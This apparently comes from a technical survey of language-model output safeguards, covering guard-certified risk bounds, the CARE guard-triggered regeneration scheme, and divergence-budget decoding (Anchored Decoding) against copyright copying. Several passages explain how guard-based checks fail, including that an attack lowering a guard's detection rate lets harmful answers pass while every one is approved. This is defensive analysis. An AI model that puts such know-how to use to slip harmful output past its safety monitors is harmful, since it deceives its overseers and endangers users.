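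The certificate's main weakness is that the guard defines the risk. Llama-Guard3, the default guard in these experiments, had an average ECE of 24.0% on answers in tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues. If errors of that size all made answers look safer, the true share of harmful answers could be 34% when the certified risk is 10%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guard's quality and that new kinds of attack may invalidate it. If human labels replaced the guard's scores for the calibration answers, the same formula would bound the real rate of harmful answers, as long as the prompts stayed similar.

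### Errors inherited from the guard

Repeated checking can't catch harmful text that the guard consistently misses. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful and the guard catches 90% of those with no false alarms. If the system regenerates every rejected answer until the guard approves, 2.4% of the final answers are harmful. If an attack lowers the guard's detection rate to 30%, the harmful share rises to 14.9%. In both cases, the guard approves every final answer, so estimating the harmful share from its verdicts would give zero.

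*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar system. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user and checks the answer with a guard every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the answer, the system deletes the withheld tokens and tries again, up to five times. In the most successful version, before trying again, the language model writes a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", which becomes part of the answer.

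The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. Without intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. Rewriting the deleted tokens lowered this to 10.06%, and adding the self-criticism lowered it to 4.53%. Holding back more text, with an average wait of about 120 tokens, lowered the rate to about 1%, although answer quality also declined.

HarmBench-Llama, the guard that triggered the rewrites, also determined these percentages, so a harmful answer that it missed would count as safe. The remaining 4.53% are presumably answers that the guard flagged but CARE released anyway, because it continues after its last failed attempt. Refusing to answer at that point would remove most of these cases, but none of the harmful answers that the guard misses.

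CARE uses only the guard's yes-or-no verdict, so missed cases matter more than badly calibrated probabilities. In tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues, HarmBench-Llama's F1 score ranged from 70.6% on Llama 2's answers to 100% on those of an early Qwen model. Its verdicts may therefore be fairly reliable for CARE's language model but much less reliable for another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as safe as its guard, and that an attack that fools the guard would prevent any rewriting.

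## Limiting how far the output departs from a safe model

Automata and classifiers both need someone to define what is unacceptable, with a list of strings or a set of labelled texts. A publisher that doesn't want its writing assistant to copy protected novels would have to list every novel the language model may have memorised. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim when given the book's first few words.

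*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of forbidden text with a second, safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Most of the output's quality comes from a strong model that may have memorised protected books, but the decoder limits how far the output distribution can depart from the safe model's. The safe model is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel that was not in its training data, so a decoder that stays close enough to it should also be unlikely to do so.

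### The divergence budget

The distance measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the decoder's distribution over texts, its divergence from the safe model is

D(q ‖ p_safe) = Σ q(text) × ln(q(text) / p_safe(text)), summing over all texts

The divergence grows as q gives more probability to texts that are improbable under the safe model. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The user chooses a limit of K nats, and the decoder must keep the divergence at or below K for every prompt.

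Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced this condition, which they called near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They modelled it on US copyright law, under which a plaintiff must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar.

Ideally, the decoder would use the distribution closest to the strong model among all those within the budget. Finding it over whole texts is intractable, so He and colleagues solve a smaller problem at each token t, with an allowance of kₜ nats:

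minimise D(qₜ ‖ p_strong) subject to D(qₜ ‖ p_safe) ≤ kₜ

The solution is a weighted geometric mean, as in GeLaTo:

qₜ(v) ∝ p_safe(v)¹⁻ʷ × p_strong(v)ʷ

At every step, the program searches for the largest weight w on the strong model, between 0 and 1, that keeps the combined distribution within the allowance. If the strong model's own distribution is already within the allowance, w is 1 and the safe model has no effect.

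Suppose the strong model has memorised a sentence in which the next word is "lantern". It gives "lantern" a probability of 0.98 and "lamp" 0.02, while the safe model reverses these probabilities. (The numbers are invented, and each word is one token.) Using the strong model unchanged would make the output diverge from the safe model by 3.74 nats. With a limit of 1.5 nats, w is about 0.53 and the decoder writes "lantern" 56% of the time.

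### Saving and spending

For texts of up to n tokens, the basic allowance is k = K/n per token. The two models agree on most ordinary words, so the decoder often spends less than that and saves the rest for later. At token t, the allowance is

kₜ = max(0, t × k − nats spent so far − d)

The last term, d, is the prefix debt. He and colleagues found that copying tends to start early in a continuation, so they reduce the initial allowance when the prompt looks memorised. For each token of the prompt, the program computes ln(p_strong / p_safe), and d is the average of the five largest values, counting negative ones as zero. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the decoder may therefore have to use the safe model alone for the first few tokens.

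The proof that the budget holds for the whole text uses the chain rule for divergence. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of q(text) / p_safe(text) is a sum over its tokens. Averaging this sum over the decoder's texts gives

D(q ‖ p_safe) = average over the decoder's texts of Σ D(qₜ ‖ p_safe), summing over tokens t

where each term on the right compares the two next-token distributions after the same text. The allowance never lets the total spent exceed t × k after t tokens, whichever text the decoder is writing. The total is therefore at most n × k = K for every text, and so is the average. Solving the problem token by token may give a worse distribution than the ideal one, but it doesn't weaken this bound.

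### From divergence to the probability of an event

A publisher cares about the probability of copying, not about nats. Let E be any event, such as "the output contains this page", with probability a under the decoder and b under the safe model. Sorting all texts into two groups, those in E and the rest, can't increase the divergence, so

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ K

The left side is the sum of three parts:

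- a ln(1/b),
- (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − b)), which is never negative,
- a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a), which is never below −ln 2.

Dropping the second part and replacing the third by −ln 2 gives a ln(1/b) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

P(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/P_safe(E))

Suppose the safe model would write the page once in a trillion texts, and K is 5. The bound is then (5 + 0.69) / 27.6, or about 0.21. A model can therefore stay within the budget and still write the page in about one text in five.

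This weakness comes from the divergence itself, since the exact limit is still 0.20. A decoder that reaches this limit gives a fifth of its texts a log-probability about 26 nats higher than the safe model does, and the rest a log-probability 0.2 nats lower, so the average difference is 5 nats. Vyas and colleagues prove a much stronger bound when this difference stays close to its average, but memorisation tends to produce a few huge values.

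Another measure, the max-divergence, uses the largest log ratio instead of the average. Limiting it to K gives P(E) ≤ eᴷ × P_safe(E), a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the same example. He et al. also built a version with this guarantee, which caps each token's probability at a fixed multiple of the safe model's. Compared with the main version, it offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

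With either measure, the bound gives no information once K reaches ln(1/P_safe(E)), the surprisal of E. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is exact. When K equals the surprisal, a decoder could produce E every time.

### Why the decoder can do better than its bound

Suppose ten memorised words in a row have the same probabilities as "lantern". The safe model writes all ten with probability 0.02¹⁰, a surprisal of 39.1 nats. An allowance of 1.5 nats per token gives a budget of 15 nats over these words, so the probability of copying all ten is bounded by 0.40. But the decoder picks each memorised word with probability 56%, so it copies all ten only 0.3% of the time. Reaching the bound would require a single choice at the start about whether to copy the whole sentence, whereas Anchored Decoding samples each word separately.

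The decoder can lose this protection if it carries over unused nats from earlier words. With 25 nats left over from ordinary words, it can follow the strong model on each of the ten words, which uses 3.74 nats per word. It then copies the sentence 82% of the time.

### What the published budgets guarantee

He and colleagues tested values of k from 0.1 to 20 with texts of up to 200 tokens. At k = 1.5, the budget for a 200-token text is 300 nats. Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of 50-token windows from 758 protected passages under the same safe model, given the true text before each window. The median was 159.8 nats. The table applies the event bound to a window with this surprisal.

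| k | Budget after 50 tokens | Bound for the first 50 tokens | Full budget | Bound with the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 0.47 | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.94 | 600 | 1 |

Vijayavallabh uses the full budget and concludes that setting k = 3 gives no guarantee about the passages. The proof gives a slightly better bound for copying at the start, because the decoder can't yet have used more than 50 × k. The full budget is available for the last 50 tokens if the earlier text used none of it. Ordinary text used about 0.86 nats per token when the decoder could follow the strong model freely. After 150 such tokens, k = 1.5 would still leave 171 nats for the last 50, more than the median window needs.

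Longer passages don't help, because the budget grows with length just as the surprisal does. A max-divergence budget of 100 nats would be far more informative, since it limits the median window's probability to about 10⁻²⁶. Large bounds are a problem for near access-freeness more generally. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) attributes them to the sharp probability spikes that memorisation causes on a few tokens.

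### Copying, quality and cost

The measured results are much better than the bounds. He and colleagues used the decoder to continue passages from 16 protected novels and averaged six measures of overlap with the real text. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to rate fluency from 1 to 5 and to check the claims in generated biographies against search results. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B, a safe model that they trained. "Longest copied run" is the average length of the longest word sequence shared with the novel.

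| Decoder | Longest copied run | Fluency | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 1.7 words | 3.02 | 9% |
| k = 0.5 | 1.7 words | 3.52 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 1.7 words | 3.86 | 48% |
| k = 3 | 2.2 words | 4.01 | 53% |
| k = 5 | 3.5 words | 4.02 | 53% |
| k = 10 | 5.8 words | 4.02 | 54% |
| Strong model alone | 10.7 words | 4.04 | 52% |

At k = 1.5, the decoder closed more than 99% of the copying gap between the two models and kept most of the strong model's quality. It also solved 48.8% of a sample of programming tasks, compared with 50.6% for the strong model and 1.8% for the safe one. The paper's main comparison requires closing at least 75% of the gap. Anchored Decoding meets this requirement at k = 5, where 53% of its claims are supported, compared with 44% for TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from a small model.

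These results are good evidence that the method reduces copying of these novels, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Vijayavallabh tested nine pairs of models, each made up of a safe model and one that had memorised protected passages. Near-verbatim copying began when k reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the safe model's surprisal per token, which is about where the budget becomes large enough to allow the whole passage.

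A smaller k also removes facts that only the strong model has learned. TinyComma, the safe model, described the South Korean singer IU as an American man. The biography gave her birthplace as Los Angeles at k = 0.5 and as Seoul only at k = 1. The decoder can't distinguish a memorised novel from rare knowledge, because both are likely under the strong model and unlikely under the safe one. He et al. found that, as k increased, factual accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

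Running the small safe model alongside the 70-billion-parameter one adds 2.6% to the arithmetic and makes generation take about 1.1 times as long. The program can compute the prefix debt while both models process the prompt, so this step adds almost no delay.

### Models with different tokenisers

The geometric mean needs both models to give probabilities to the same tokens. He and his colleagues therefore trained TinyComma with Llama 3.1's tokenizer. Comma 7B, a stronger safe model, has its own tokenizer, so they work with bytes for this model and others. A program called ByteSampler adds up the probabilities of all valid tokens that would continue the text with a given byte. This turns each model into one that predicts the next byte, without changing the distribution over texts. The optimisation and the proof then work as before, with bytes in place of tokens.

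The allowance k now applies to each byte, so with a limit of 800 bytes (roughly 200 tokens), k = 0.5 gives a budget of 400 nats. When Comma 7B and Llama 3.1 70B were used together at this setting, the longest copied run averaged 1.7 words and 47% of claims were supported. With Llama alone, the figures were 10.4 words and 52%.

Byte-level decoding took 1.5 times as long as decoding with the strong model alone. The first byte took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.14, almost entirely because of the prefix debt, which requires a byte calculation at every position of the prompt. Leaving out the prefix debt reduced the wait to 0.19 seconds but gave slightly worse results.

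### Choosing among the safe model's own drafts

Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose budget doesn't grow with length: draw N drafts from the safe model alone and output one of them, chosen by any rule. The decoder can output a text only if at least one draft is that text, which has a probability of at most N × p_safe(text). Adding this up over all texts in E gives

P(E) ≤ N × P_safe(E)

With N drafts, the max-divergence budget is ln N, or 4.2 nats for 64 drafts. For the median window, the bound is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Vijayavallabh also tested an adversarial rule that picked the draft to which a memorising model assigned the highest probability. Even with 256 drafts, the rule produced no near-verbatim copy of any of the 100 protected passages.

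However, choosing among the safe model's drafts can't produce better text than that model sometimes writes by itself. It didn't make biographies more accurate, and on a server that runs only the safe model, 64 drafts needed about 22 times as much computation as Anchored Decoding. When the two methods used roughly equal computation, a language-model judge preferred Anchored Decoding.

### Compared with an automaton ban

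A divergence budget needs no list of forbidden strings and, unlike a calibrated threshold, no labelled outputs. The event E can include every token spelling and close paraphrase of a passage, even from a book nobody listed. But someone still has to know or estimate P_safe(E), and a larger event has a lower surprisal. If Vijayavallabh's safe model never copies a passage in 3,000 drafts, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of copying is below 0.1%. An event with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of about 6.9 nats, so a Kullback–Leibler budget of 7 nats gives no protection against it.

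The bound prevents copying only if the safe model doesn't itself copy protected text. Vijayavallabh found no copying by Comma 7B or five other openly licensed models, but OLMo-2-13B, whose training data are public but not all openly licensed, copied up to 6 of 50 passages. The results of such a test depend on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B copied none of the passages when prompted with 14 tokens of each, but copied 31 of 50 when prompted with 150. Even openly licensed text can contain famous lines quoted in a blog post. If a user pastes a protected page into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably copy it, so the bound allows the decoder to copy it too.

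An automaton gives the listed strings a probability of zero, while a divergence budget only limits how probable they can be. The limit also applies to each response separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. When a developer can list the passages to block, a ban also interferes little with ordinary output. In Vijayavallabh's tests, a memorising model copied 42% of the words in the listed works. Blocking short sequences from those works reduced this to 2%, and the block never triggered on 850 ordinary prompts.

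A developer can combine the two methods by applying the ban to both models before computing the geometric mean. The listed strings then have zero probability, and the budget limits how far the output departs from the banned version of the safe model.
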